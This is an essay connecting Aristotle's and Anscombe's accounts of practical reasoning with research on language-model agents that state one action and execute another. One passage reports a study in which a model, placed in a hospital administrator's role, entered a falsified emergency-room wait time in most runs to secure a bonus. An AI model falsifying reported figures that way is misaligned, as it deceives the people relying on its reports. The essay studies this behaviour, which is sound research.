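# Practical syllogisms that end in action and the knowing-doing gap in language-model agents

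## Practical reasoning, language-model agents and the gap between knowing and doing

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, and theoretical reasoning is reasoning about what is the case. Aristotle, and in the twentieth century the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, held that practical reasoning ends in an action, whereas theoretical reasoning ends in a proposition that the reasoner comes to believe. Since 2024, researchers who test language models as agents, letting them play games or use software instead of only answering questions, have reported cases in which a model correctly works out in writing which action would serve its goal and then takes a different one. If practical reasoning ends in action, it is unclear what to call the model's correct reasoning.

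### Where a piece of practical reasoning ends

In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) define practical reason as the general human capacity to decide through reflection what to do. They call it practical both because it is about action and because it moves people to act.

A woman about to leave the house sees dark clouds to the west. She thinks that clouds like that bring rain and that they are coming her way, so it will rain. This is theoretical reasoning, and it leaves her with a belief. She then reasons that she wants to stay dry, that it will rain, and that the umbrella by the door would keep her dry. Philosophers call reasoning laid out like this a practical syllogism. Its premises are about an end and about the means or the situation, and the reasoner draws a conclusion from them, though philosophers disagree about what that conclusion is.

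On the action view, held by Anscombe and, on the usual reading, Aristotle, the conclusion is her taking the umbrella. On the intention view, it is her intention to take the umbrella, which she may not carry out. On the judgement view, it is her judgement that she should take it.

The choice between these views matters mainly if she walks out without the umbrella. The action view then implies that she never reached the conclusion, whatever she said to herself. The other two views allow that she finished reasoning and that something went wrong afterwards. If she left the umbrella on purpose while still judging that she should take it, her failure is akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against what one knows or judges best.

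### How a language-model agent acts

A language model receives text and produces more text, so it cannot press a button or move a chess piece by itself. An agent also needs ordinary code that builds the prompt, processes the reply, calls outside tools and keeps the loop running. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness.

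A task from Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, shows the parts of a practical syllogism. The prompt places the model in a room with five buttons, labelled red, green, blue, yellow and orange, and gives it the goal of maximising total reward. It asks for brief step-by-step thinking and then a final answer in the form ACTION=X. The history so far lists, in order, rewards of 0.3 for green, 0.1 for blue, −0.5 for orange, 0.5 for red and 0.24 for green again, with no presses of yellow.

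The model replies with at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the reply is the rationale, or chain of thought, in which the model reasons before acting. The rationale often contains a stated decision, which is a sentence naming the button to press. The executed action follows the rationale as a string such as ACTION=red. A small program searches the reply for that pattern, extracts the colour, presses the simulated button and collects the reward. It then adds the action and the reward to the history, and the model receives the longer prompt at the next step.

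An agent's stated decision and its executed action are both text from the same model in the same reply. The difference between them is where the words appear in the reply and what a few lines of code do with them, whereas for the woman in the hall, deciding on the umbrella and reaching for it are quite different kinds of event. Only the executed action changes anything outside the model. If the model writes "yellow is untried, so I should press yellow" but ends its reply with ACTION=red, the program presses red. The history that Schmied and colleagues feed back to the model contains actions and rewards but not rationales, so the next prompt would show the press of red but not the argument for yellow.

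When the program of Schmied and colleagues finds no valid action string, it presses a button at random. *LMAct* (Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), a set of games and control tasks, keeps only the text after the keyword "Action:" and discards the reasoning. It deliberately rejects even a sensible move if the format is wrong, and substitutes a random legal move. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a collection of six games, tells the agent that its action was invalid and carries out a default, such as doing nothing or going north. So some of the actions in an experiment's log come from the harness rather than the model, and anyone counting cases where a model acted against its own stated decision has to exclude them first.

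The model writes the action string after the rationale, with the rationale as part of its input, so the reasoning can influence the action, though it may not in a given case. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, point out that a written rationale need not reflect the computation behind the answer. They also study agents that produce no rationale, because the underlying models score a supplied list of options in a single pass and write no text. In many working agents, the executed action is a tool call, a formatted request that makes the harness run a search or a calculation.

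### Bandits, exploration and regret

The five-button room is a bandit task, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. Each choice brings a reward and some information about the chosen arm.

Suppose there are three arms, A, B and C, with true average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and individual payouts vary around these averages. The agent tries each arm once and gets 0.4 from A, 0.6 from B and, by bad luck, 0.3 from C. Exploiting means pulling the arm with the best average so far, which is B, while exploring means pulling an arm to learn more about it. An agent that only exploits will probably stay with B for good, because B's observed average will fall towards 0.5, which is still higher than the single results from A and C.

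Regret measures what this costs. It is the reward the agent could have expected from always pulling the best arm, minus what it could expect from the arms it did pull:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, $\mu_{a_t}$ is that of the arm pulled at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of pulls, which Schmied and colleagues set at 50. Each pull of A adds 0.6 to the regret, each pull of B adds 0.3, and C adds nothing. The agent that sticks with B accumulates 0.9 over its first three pulls and 47 × 0.3 = 14.1 over the rest, for a total of 15. An agent that pulls every arm five times before settling accumulates 4.5 over those fifteen pulls, and nothing more if they are enough to show that C is the best. Choosing at random adds 0.3 per pull on average, which also comes to 15, so in this unlucky run the pure exploiter does no better than chance.

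The same idea applies to a single decision. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the regret of a move in a grid world as the value of the best position the agent could have reached minus the value of the position it reached.

High regret alone does not show a gap between knowing and doing. The agent stuck on B had high regret because it had learned too little, though it acted on everything it had learned. An experimenter also needs independent evidence of what the agent worked out. One way to get it is to give the model an explicit rule for choosing, such as UCB (upper confidence bound), which favours arms that have yielded high rewards or that the model has seldom tried. The experimenter can then compare the arm the model calculates to be best under the rule with the arm it pulls.

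### The phrase "knowing-doing gap"

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traces the phrase "knowing-doing gap" in the language-model literature to Schmied and colleagues and, before them, to a management book, *The knowing-doing gap* (Pfeffer and Sutton, 2000). Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton, two Stanford professors, spent four years comparing successful and less successful companies. According to Stanford News Service's *Smart talk, too little action plagues firms, researchers say*, they argued that the gap between knowing and doing in companies was larger than the gap between knowledge and ignorance. Managers often agreed on what good practice was and admitted that they did not follow it. Pfeffer and Sutton partly blamed a widespread belief that "talk is something that happens now, and action is something that happens later", along with fear, internal competition, bad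 measurement and reliance on precedent. None of this carries over directly to software, since the knowledge and the failure to act may involve different people and be months apart in a firm, but can both occur in one short reply from a language-model agent.

Researchers began applying the phrase "knowing-doing gap" to game-playing agents in late 2024. Paglieri and colleagues used it, without citing the book, for models that ate rotten food in the dungeon game NetHack even though they called it dangerous when asked. Within weeks, Ruoss and colleagues used it for models that had expert knowledge of chess but played poorly, and connected it with what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called "know-how" in 1949. Schmied and colleagues then gave a general definition, in which a model has knowledge about a task, or can describe the consequences of its behaviour, but fails to use this when it acts.

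That definition is loose, and researchers have since applied the phrase to failures that have rather little in common.

**Stating the right action and taking another.** This use is the closest to the philosophers' question. *PaperGuide* (2026) includes a clean test of it, using a three-arm bandit and scoring separately whether the model identifies the best arm and whether it pulls it. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, identified the best arm on 13.7% of steps and both identified and pulled it on 5.7%, so it acted on its correct conclusions about 42% of the time. On the other 86.3% of steps, the model had no correct conclusion to act on, so those steps are not evidence of a gap.

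How an experiment detects the stated decision also matters. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tests decisions about cancer treatment. It reports that on 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. However, a text can mention a biopsy to argue against it, so a mention is weaker evidence than a stated decision.

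Other experiments use separate conversations to test what a model judges right and what it does, as with the rotten food. Reblitz-Richardson describes a case in which Dana, a hospital administrator, must report the average emergency-room wait, which is thirty-eight minutes. A figure below thirty would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked in the third person what Dana should do, the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently chose the honest figure. When placed in Dana's position, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed screening, it acted against its own judgment about one time in five.

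This looks much like akrasia, but the two conversations differed in more than point of view. The model could reason before it judged, while in Dana's position it had to answer with a single letter. When Reblitz-Richardson had it reason about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its judgement. So at least some of the gap comes from whether the model reasoned before it replied.

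Van Duijn and colleagues use the phrase "knowing-doing gap" mainly for cases where a model states an algorithm correctly but fails to execute it. For example, a model writes correct Python code for a problem, but when asked to solve the problem itself, it fails to follow that code and gets the values of the variables wrong between steps. They compare this to a person who can explain long division but still makes a mistake when dividing 12345 by 42. Their remedy is to run the code in an ordinary interpreter. They credit the observation to the 2024 papers, but the rotten food case is different because avoiding the food takes no long calculation. A model that loses track of its variables may never work out the right action, in which case it has not acted against its own conclusion.

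**Representing something without acting on it.** Here the model need not state anything, because the evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from the model's internal activations. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found that activations in four small models often carried the information that a question called for a calculator or a search, even when the model didn't call the tool. Okcu and colleagues report a similar "belief-action gap" in grid worlds. They add the standard caution that a successful probe shows that information is available inside the model, but not whether the model uses it. Describing that information as "knowledge" therefore claims more than the probe shows, and describing it as the conclusion of a piece of reasoning claims even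 more.

**Reading the situation correctly and choosing badly.** *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test in which agents manage an inventory, describes the gap as holding or stating correct beliefs about the task and failing to act on them. These include both beliefs about the situation and beliefs about what to do. Li and colleagues asked eighteen systems factual questions about thousands of agent situations and, separately, asked each system for the next action. The strongest system, the reasoning model GPT-6.1, chose the right action 88% of the time, and 85% of its errors came in situations where it had answered every factual question correctly, so this pattern is not limited to small or old models. But the facts in these questions were often not enough to determine what to do. In simulated household tasks, telling one of the faster systems its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 percentage points,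 while supplying facts raised it by at most 5. Such a system has the premises about its situation but has not yet worked out the means.

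## Aristotle's examples: the man who walks and the man who makes a cloak

The action view goes back to Chapter 7 of *De Motu Animalium*, Aristotle's short treatise on how animals move (701a in the standard Greek edition). Aristotle asks why thinking sometimes leads to action and sometimes doesn't. He compares acting with theoretical reasoning, where someone who thinks of the two premises together grasps the conclusion at once. When the premises are about what to do, he says, the conclusion is an action.

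### The man who walks

Line by line, his first example is:

- Every man should walk.
- I am a man.
- Straightaway he walks.

The first two lines are thoughts, while the third describes something a passer-by could see. In a related example, the man thinks that no man should walk and that he is a man, and he immediately stays where he is, so keeping still can also be a conclusion.

Aristotle uses the first premise to show a pattern, though it is strange as advice because it gives no time or distance. He says the premises of action are of two kinds, "of the good and of the possible". One identifies something worth doing, and the other connects it to the person and what he can do now.

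"Straightaway" translates the Greek *euthus*. Price (2016), in *Choice and Action in Aristotle*, lists six places in this chapter, and one in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle uses the word for the step from premises to action. Price takes it to rule out both a lapse of time and a causal intermediary. Suppose the man thought the premises, then judged "I should walk", and then walked because of that judgement. The judgement would be the conclusion and the walk its effect, as the judgement view holds. Price points out that the premises would then explain only why the man made the judgement, and a sincere "I should walk" that came to him without any reasoning would move him just as well.

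Aristotle adds the proviso that the man acts as long as nothing compels or prevents him. The claim would be false without it, since a crowd may carry along a man who has reason to stay still, and a man who has reason to walk may have a broken leg. With the proviso, Aristotle is claiming that the premises normally lead to action, so a failure to act needs an explanation. Price reads the proviso as covering the whole step from premises to action. On this reading, the broken leg, if the man knows about it, cancels or suspends the conclusion itself. He doesn't first reach a conclusion and then fail to carry it out.

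The proviso could easily make the claim empty, because no case could count against Aristotle if every failure to act is taken to show that something got in the way. A broken leg avoids this problem because a doctor can find it without knowing anything about the man's reasoning. The hard case is a man who thinks both premises but stays in his chair, even though his legs are sound and the road is open.

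### The man who makes a cloak

"Straightaway" suits a walk better than it suits Aristotle's next example, in which a man thinks that he ought to make something good and that a house is good, and straightaway makes a house. Nobody makes a house straightaway. The cloak example comes next and is longer:

- I need something to cover me.
- A cloak would cover me.
- So I need a cloak.
- I should make whatever I need.
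- I need a cloak.
- He makes a cloak.

The first of the two inferences here ends at "I need a cloak", which describes the man's situation but doesn't commit him to any particular action, since he could buy or borrow one. Price observes that the next premise, that he should make whatever he needs, makes the thinking practical. That premise isn't true in general, so it has to belong to a special context, such as that of a man who makes his own clothes.

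Aristotle then comments that the conclusion, "I must make a cloak", is an action, although it looks like a judgement that the man could write down or later take back. The man goes on to reason that if there is to be a cloak, there must first be B, and if B, then A, so he does A at once. Suppose that B is weaving the cloth and A is fetching the wool. The man then reaches the conclusion that Aristotle calls an action before working out that he needs wool, and well before standing up.

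Editions of the Greek text differ in the last line of the example. Martha Nussbaum's 1978 edition has "I should make a cloak", while Oliver Primavesi's newer text, which Price follows, has "he makes a cloak". If Primavesi is right, Aristotle reports that the man makes a cloak and immediately refers to the same conclusion as "I should make a cloak". Price thinks this shows conclusively that Aristotle counts the man as already making a cloak when he reaches the judgement.

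According to Price, the man has stopped wondering whether to make a cloak and now wonders only how, and working out how is part of making it. Price imagines looking in on a friend bent over drawings and calculations, who says he is making a cloak in a new style. Nobody would correct him just because he hasn't cut any cloth. On this reading, drawing the conclusion is the first stage of acting on the premises. The claim holds only by default, because sudden paralysis may stop the man from ever starting, or he may be interrupted, so that he was making a cloak but never made one.

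This is much weaker than saying that the conclusion is the action. It also works better for cloaks than for walks, because planning a cloak is recognisably part of making one, while a man who thinks "I should walk" and stays seated has not obviously begun to walk.

Price admits that judging that one should do something sounds nothing like doing it, and tries to close the distance with Aristotle's notion of choice (*prohairesis*), a desire, reached by deliberation, for something in one's own power. Aristotle notes that people choose to get or avoid things, whereas nobody "believes to get" anything. Price concludes that the object of a choice is an act, such as making a cloak, rather than a proposition. He sets out practical reasoning accordingly, and applied to the cloak his scheme looks like this:

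- Starting-point: to get a covering.
- To get a covering, one should make a cloak.
- To make a cloak, one should fetch wool.
- End-point: to fetch wool.

The reasoning starts and ends with an act, and the two middle lines are propositions. The man can both choose and do the act of fetching wool, but he can only judge the proposition "that I should fetch wool" to be true, not do it. So on Price's account choice is closer to action than judgement is, and the judgement counts as part of the action only because it accompanies the choice.

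### Sweet things, and acting against what one knows

Aristotle repeats the claim in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* while explaining akrasia (chapter 3, 1147a–b). Socrates had held that nobody acts against what he judges best, and that people who seem to do so are ignorant. Aristotle replies that this plainly contradicts the observed facts. He means something narrower by akrasia than modern philosophers do. Müller (2015) explains in *Aristotle on Actions from Lack of Control* that Aristotle's akratic gives in to an appetite against a decision he has reached by deliberation and not withdrawn, and that he feels the conflict. Acting against a judgement alone would not count as akrasia in this sense.

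This time Aristotle's example is that everything sweet ought to be tasted, and this is sweet. He says that when the two opinions combine into one, the soul must affirm the conclusion if the matter is theoretical, and must act immediately if it is practical. Someone who has in mind that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man must affirm that Socrates is mortal. Aristotle applies the same "must" to tasting the sweet thing, again provided that the man is able to act and nothing prevents him.

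If that is right, akrasia looks impossible. Anyone who puts the premises together acts, so a man who doesn't act, and has no obstacle in his way, can't have put them together. But the akratic is meant to be someone who knows better. According to Müller, Aristotle holds that nobody can act against his knowledge when he is actively using it and sees that it applies, but also that people do act against their knowledge. Müller says the difficulty for any interpreter is to make these two claims compatible.

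Aristotle describes an akratic who has a general opinion that forbids him to taste. He also thinks that everything sweet is pleasant and that this thing is sweet, the second of these opinions is active, and he has an appetite. By the general opinion he should avoid the thing, but appetite can move his body, and he eats. His opinions do not contradict each other, since sweets can be both pleasant and forbidden. His appetite conflicts with the general opinion, so making his opinions more consistent would not help him.

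Aristotle explains the man's failure by the way he has his knowledge. A person can have knowledge without using it, or use the general premise but not the particular one. A man may know that dry food is good for every man, that he is a man, and that food of a certain kind is dry, yet not know, or not bring to mind, that the food in front of him is of that kind. A person can also have knowledge in the way that someone asleep, mad or drunk has it. Aristotle says that akratic people are in a similar condition, because strong anger and appetite alter the body.

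### Reciting Empedocles

People who give in to temptation often say, as they do it, that they shouldn't. A man who says "I shouldn't be eating this" while eating cake seems to have the knowledge and to be using it, since he has just applied it to the cake.

Aristotle answers that saying the words does not prove knowledge. Men in the grip of passion can recite scientific proofs and the verses of Empedocles, an earlier philosopher who wrote his theory of nature as poetry. People who have just begun to learn a science can string its phrases together without yet knowing it, because it takes time to become part of them. Aristotle concludes that an akratic's words mean no more than an actor's lines.

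These people lack different things. The drunk may understand the verses when he is sober, but drink has temporarily cut him off from what he knows. The learner never had the knowledge. The actor may understand every word but isn't asserting any of it. Aristotle seems to find the drunk the closest match, since he says that the akratic regains his knowledge as a man who has been drunk or asleep does. He returns to the drunk at the end of the chapter, saying that the akratic either lacks the "last premiss" or has it only in the sense of talking, as a drunken man may utter Empedocles. The learner also shows that a person can produce the right sentences before he understands them, as well as after he has lost that understanding.

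Aristotle argues that the same sentence can come from someone who knows and from someone who doesn't. Speech can still sometimes be evidence of knowledge, but he needs another way to tell the two people apart. Otherwise he would infer from the eating that the man did not really know, and then explain the eating by the man's not knowing. He has some independent evidence, because rage and sexual appetite visibly change people's bodies and drive a few of them mad. This evidence is less convincing for someone who calmly takes a second slice.

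Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*, considers a reading on which drawing the practical conclusion is performing the action. The akratic then lacks knowledge only because he has not acted. His intellect need not have failed, since passion was stronger than reason. Kraut finds this reading hard to defend because Aristotle remarks that the akratic recovers his knowledge. A man who has eaten the cake cannot later regain the act of not eating it, but he can regain a full recognition that he should not have eaten it, so the knowledge he lost must be something other than the act.

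The meaning of "last premiss" is also uncertain, and it affects where the reasoning ends. Müller notes that some scholars take the phrase to mean the conclusion. If it instead means a premise about the thing in front of him, the akratic never reaches a conclusion, and the action view can still be right. If it means the conclusion, he concludes, at least in words, "I should not taste this", and tastes anyway. Aristotle would then be treating a practical conclusion as something a person can state and fail to act on. Neither reading fits the whole chapter easily. Aristotle has said that the akratic's opinion "this is sweet" is active, so it is hard to see which particular premise is missing, but if the man did reach the right conclusion, he should have acted on it.

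Moss (2009) quotes an earlier passage of the *Ethics* in which Aristotle praises akratic people's reason for urging them correctly, which suggests that they get far in reasoning about what to do. Moss also reports Dahl's view that the akratic has the relevant knowledge but hasn't integrated it into her character. This view fits the learner, who has not yet made a science part of himself, better than the drunk.

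### What did Aristotle mean by a practical conclusion?

In *Is There Anything Logically Distinctive About Practical Syllogisms?*, Gourinat argues that the conclusion may be either an action or a proposition that "one should do something", followed immediately by action. This view covers all the examples. The walking man supports the first option, since Aristotle gives him no concluding sentence. The cloak example supports the second, because Aristotle puts its conclusion into words. The passage on sweet things also supports the second, because a single opinion results from the premises before the man acts.

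If the conclusion is a proposition, the reasoning is complete before the action starts, however short the interval, and only the word "immediately" distinguishes this reading from the judgement view. Some translators have Aristotle say that the conclusion "becomes" the action, which would fit a proposition that turns into an action. Price finds that version tempting but doubts that the Greek word order allows it.

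Klaus Corcilius takes a more radical view. In *Praktische Syllogismen bei Aristoteles* (Corcilius, 2008), he argues that the idea of reasoning which itself implies motion is alien to Aristotle's philosophy of nature. In his view, human deliberation is real reasoning, but it isn't deductive and doesn't immediately result in action. The syllogisms of the *De Motu* are deductive in form, but they are only an analogy for what sets an animal moving. He thinks syllogisms can also help explain a human action after the event. *Two Jobs for Aristotle's Practical Syllogism?* (Corcilius, 2009) accordingly rejects the common assumption that one kind of syllogism explains both animal motion and human deliberation.

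Corcilius interprets Aristotle's examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025). On his reading, "Every human being should walk" stands for a desire, and "I am a human being" stands for a cognition, usually the perception that something desirable is within reach. The resulting movement is like a conclusion in that it follows once the desire and cognition are in place. Corcilius allows that the man who makes a cloak deliberates, but holds that his deliberation only supplies the cognition, in a more demanding way than perception does. A desire and the awareness of something that would satisfy it still start him moving.

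Much of the chapter supports this. Aristotle introduces theoretical reasoning as a parallel. His last example is a thirsty creature. Appetite supplies "I want to drink", the senses supply "this is drink", and the creature drinks straightaway. He says that active desire takes the place of inquiry here, and that living creatures in general come to move this way. The treatise is meant to explain the movements of insects as well as people, and insects don't deduce anything. Pierre-Marie Morel makes the related argument in *Practical Syllogism in Context. De Motu 7 and Zoology* (2008) that the necessity of the conclusion in this chapter isn't logical.

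Other passages also seem to place thinking before acting. Aristotle says in *De Anima* that the final step of practical thought is the starting-point of action, and in the *Metaphysics* that production proceeds from the end-point of thinking. Price replies that the Greek word for "starting-point", *archē*, can also mean a beginning, which is part of what it begins. He adds that thought usually continues during an action. For example, someone writing a letter keeps thinking while moving the pen.

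The best evidence against Corcilius is Aristotle's remark that, if walking is good for man, the mind does not stop to consider the obvious premise "I am a man". Price argues that this makes sense only if the man is really reasoning, since an analogy would give no basis for distinguishing a premise he dwells on from one he passes over. According to Price, Corcilius's explanation is that thinking delays a movement that would otherwise happen spontaneously. Price finds this odd when the inference isn't obvious, because the person then needs the thinking to get to the action.

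*The practical syllogism in Aristotle* (Price, 2008) treats practical syllogisms as ordinary deductions that take on a practical function in context, not as arguments with a logic of their own. Price also distinguishes them from deliberation, which includes wondering, comparing options and running into dead ends. The syllogism is what remains after deliberation succeeds, and it links the act to the goal step by step.

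Corcilius has a strong case if we consider only the *De Motu*, since the chapter is about animals and most of its examples are too crude to be anyone's actual reasoning. His reading also easily explains the man who stays in his chair, who may have deliberated perfectly well without forming a desire strong enough to move him. Price's reading leaves unexplained why this man accepts the premises but doesn't move. The *Ethics* is harder for Corcilius. Aristotle says there that the lower animals are never akratic, because they have no universal judgements, only imagination and memory of particulars. So the akratic's general opinion about what not to taste has to be a thought he actually has, and it is hard to treat the "must" that links such opinions to action as only a comparison with reasoning.

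## Anscombe's examples: the shopping list and the vitamin syllogism

Anscombe defended Aristotle's claim that practical reasoning ends in action, but she came to it by asking how people can say what they are doing without looking to see (*Intention*, 1957). She calls this practical knowledge, and thinks that nobody can understand it without first understanding what Aristotle meant by practical reasoning. She introduces the subject with an example about shopping.

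### The shopper and the detective

A man goes round a town with a shopping list and buys the things on it. A detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the end, the two lists may contain the same words.

The shopper's list and the detective's list differ in what has to change when a list doesn't match the basket. If the shopper's list says butter and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, so he can't correct it by changing the word on the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the shopper has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and changing the word corrects it. Philosophers now call this a difference in "direction of fit", according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

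Anscombe credits the idea of a mistake in performance to Theophrastus, Aristotle's pupil. In *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning*, Alvarez (2010) explains how it applies to what people say about their own future actions. A man says, "I am going to bed at midnight." One friend replies, "You won't, because you never keep such resolutions." Another replies, "You won't, because I am going to stop you." The first friend offers evidence about the man. The second expresses a contrary intention, and for Anscombe only this reply contradicts what the man said.

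Some mismatches are not mistakes in performance. If the list asks for tackle for catching sharks and the man is shopping in Oxford, whoever wrote the list made the mistake. If he decides in the shop that he would rather have margarine, nobody has made a mistake.

Unlike Aristotle's akratic, the shopper who picks up the wrong tub, thinking it is butter, hasn't acted against his judgement, and he has no need to reconsider his reasons for wanting butter. So an action can go wrong even when the reasoning behind it is sound and the agent is trying to follow it. But the example doesn't by itself support the action view. The list is finished before the man enters the shop, so a defender of the intention view could call the list the conclusion and the shopping its execution. Anscombe's case for the action view depends on her account of what the premises of practical reasoning do.

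### Vitamin X and the pigs' tripe

Anscombe imitates Aristotle's examples with a modern one, which runs roughly as follows:

- All men over 60 benefit from vitamin X.
- Pigs' tripe is rich in vitamin X.
- I am a man over 60.
- Here is some pigs' tripe.
- So I'll have some.

The last line only puts the conclusion into words. The conclusion itself is the man's taking some tripe.

Anscombe says nobody could be tempted to think that the premises prove the last line. According to Small (2022), in *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, they do entail that the tripe on the table is good for the man insofar as it is rich in vitamin X. He could accept this and still reasonably decline the tripe because he is a vegetarian, is full, or has already taken a vitamin pill.

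Anscombe contrasts this with what she calls ordinary reasoning, in which the premises are supposed to show that a proposition is true. She complains that philosophers commonly treat practical reasoning as ordinary reasoning that ends in "I ought to do such-and-such". In her example, a man reasons that everyone with money ought to give to a beggar who asks, that the man asking him is a beggar, and that he himself has money, so he ought to give. The premises entail this conclusion, but it is a conclusion about his duty, and he can accept it without giving anything.

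The subject matter of the beggar argument does not make it practical either. Suppose John will leave Chartres at about five and drive the sixty miles to Paris at an average of sixty miles an hour. It follows that he will arrive at about six. This is reasoning about an action, and John may yet do something else, but it is a calculation of what will happen, not of what to do. *Anscombe's Intentions*, a comparison of the early printings of *Intention*, shows that Anscombe added both examples for the second edition of 1963. In the earlier text she had complained that people mistook the practical syllogism for an ethical one.

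Anscombe thinks that a general first premise strong enough to turn the vitamin syllogism into a proof would be insane. To prove that a man must eat the food in front of him, the premise would have to be something like "Every human being needs to eat all the dry food he ever sees". Negative premises, such as a ban on eating a certain food, can be general without being insane, but they lead only to not doing things.

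The premises show what Anscombe calls the "point" of the action. She defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If someone asked the man why he was eating tripe, he would answer with the vitamin premises, which explain what use eating it is to him. She adds that in practical reasoning the thing wanted must be at some distance from the immediate action, so that the person has to work out how to get it. "He killed my father, so I shall kill him" gives a reason but contains no calculation, so she does not count it as practical reasoning.

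### Reasoning that nobody recites

People rarely go through such steps in their heads, and Anscombe says that Aristotle's account would be absurd as a description of mental processes. She takes it to describe an order that is present whenever someone acts with an intention. In another example, a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump. The pump refills a house's cistern with poisoned water, and this poisons the people inside. She counts this as one action with four descriptions, each giving the means to the next. The man can say why he is moving his arm even if he was thinking about something else.

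So reciting a syllogism is neither necessary nor sufficient for reasoning practically. In the 1963 text, Anscombe distinguishes the practical syllogism proper from the "idle" one, which is only a classroom example. A teacher who writes the vitamin premises on a blackboard draws a conclusion in words, without eating anything. In the practical syllogism proper, the premises are "on active service" and the conclusion is an action.

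This distinction works well for the teacher, but less well for a man over sixty who cares about his health, goes through the premises at the table, says "so I'll have some", and then puts down his fork for no reason he can give. He wasn't doing a classroom exercise, and calling his syllogism idle only because he didn't eat would be as empty as treating every failure to act as proof of an obstacle.

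### Why "I want" is not a premise

A natural way to tell idle reasoning from the real thing would be to add a line saying what the man wants. Many philosophers do write practical syllogisms this way, beginning with "I want" and continuing with a belief about the means. Anscombe rejects an example along these lines as "formally misconceived":

- I want a Jersey cow.
- The Hereford market has good ones.
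- So I'll go there.

She would delete the first line, so that the reasoning goes directly from the fact that the Hereford market has good Jerseys to setting off for Hereford.

Nobody would go to Hereford for that reason without wanting a Jersey cow, or at least wanting to see or steal one. Anscombe's point is that this want determines how a person uses the premise, rather than being a premise itself. As Small puts it, someone trying to run the farm into the ground might avoid the market because it has good Jerseys, and someone with no interest in cows could do nothing with the information. If the want were added as a premise, it would be one more fact that could support different actions depending on what the person was after.

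The contrast is clearer in the unusual cases where a want really is a premise. Alvarez imagines someone who reasons that she wants to eat chocolate all the time, that this must be a symptom of some disorder, and that she will therefore see a doctor. She treats her craving as a fact about herself and isn't trying to satisfy it. She goes to the doctor because she wants to be healthy, and that want is not one of her premises. Anscombe later used a grimmer case, which she credited to the philosopher Anselm Müller, of a person who consults a psychiatrist because she wants to kill her parents.

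Alvarez argues separately that the premises people act on are their reasons for acting, and that a reason has to present the action as good in some way. If someone moves house because the old one has no room for her books, the lack of room counts in favour of moving, but the bare fact that she wants to move does not. Moving is her goal, and she usually has reasons for wanting it. So for Alvarez, "I want to move" states the goal of her reasoning. It seems like a first premise because people often say it first.

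This argument assumes that people see some good in what they intentionally do. Anscombe did hold that wanting aims at what the agent conceives as good, which may not actually be good. But as Frey (2016) notes in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good*, many philosophers reply that people often do things intentionally without seeing any good in them. The Jersey cow argument does not need the assumption, because it depends only on the difference between a fact and what someone does with it. A separate difficulty is that a premise that a person should take the means to what she wants would seem to need a further premise that she should apply the first, and so on.

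### The same considerations in a different service

In *Intention*, Anscombe wrote that practical and theoretical reasoning differ in form. She partly withdrew this in the essay "Practical Inference", written in 1974. Small sets out an example from the essay with two premises: if plants take in certain substances, XYZ, they will grow spectacularly, and if XYZ are in the soil, the plants will take them in.

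An observer who finds XYZ in the soil can conclude from these premises that the plants will grow spectacularly. A gardener who wants spectacular plants can go through the premises in the opposite direction and put XYZ in the soil. In general, given "if p, then q" and "if q, then r", a person who believes p may come to believe r, and a person who wants r may make p true if they can do so straight away. Anscombe concludes that the considerations and their logical relations are the same in both cases, and that the main difference is the "service" to which people put them. She says she must "make amends to Aristotle", whom she had blamed for treating the two kinds of inference as just the same.

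She reached this position partly by arguing with Anthony Kenny, who had proposed a special logic for practical reasoning. Kenny's logic uses "fiats", which represent things as to be brought about, and it reverses the direction of ordinary inference. In ordinary logic, "I eat this" and "this contains vitamin X" together entail "I get some vitamin X". Kenny's logic therefore lets me start with the aim of getting some vitamin X, add that this contains it, and conclude that I am to eat this. It handles the tripe example well because it allows a person to choose a sufficient means even when there are others.

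Anscombe objected that Kenny's logic leaves out necessary means. To drive to work I have to start the engine, but starting the engine doesn't entail getting to work, so I can't infer in this logic that I should start it. The logic also permits silly additions. Eating tripe while standing on one leg entails eating tripe, so a man who aims to eat tripe could infer that he should do so standing on one leg. Her deepest objection was that a second logic is unnecessary if it only reverses the first. Small compares the two logics to the road between Thebes and Athens, which is the same road in both directions.

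Alvarez recalls another example from the essay, which shows how the goal determines both which facts matter and where the reasoning stops. Someone works out that a bottle contains something poisonous to humans. If his goal is suicide, the next premise is that he is human, and if it is murder, the next premise is that his victim is. The reasoning may be valid in either case. Anscombe holds that the validity of practical reasoning doesn't depend on the goodness of its end, just as the validity of theoretical reasoning doesn't depend on the truth of its premises.

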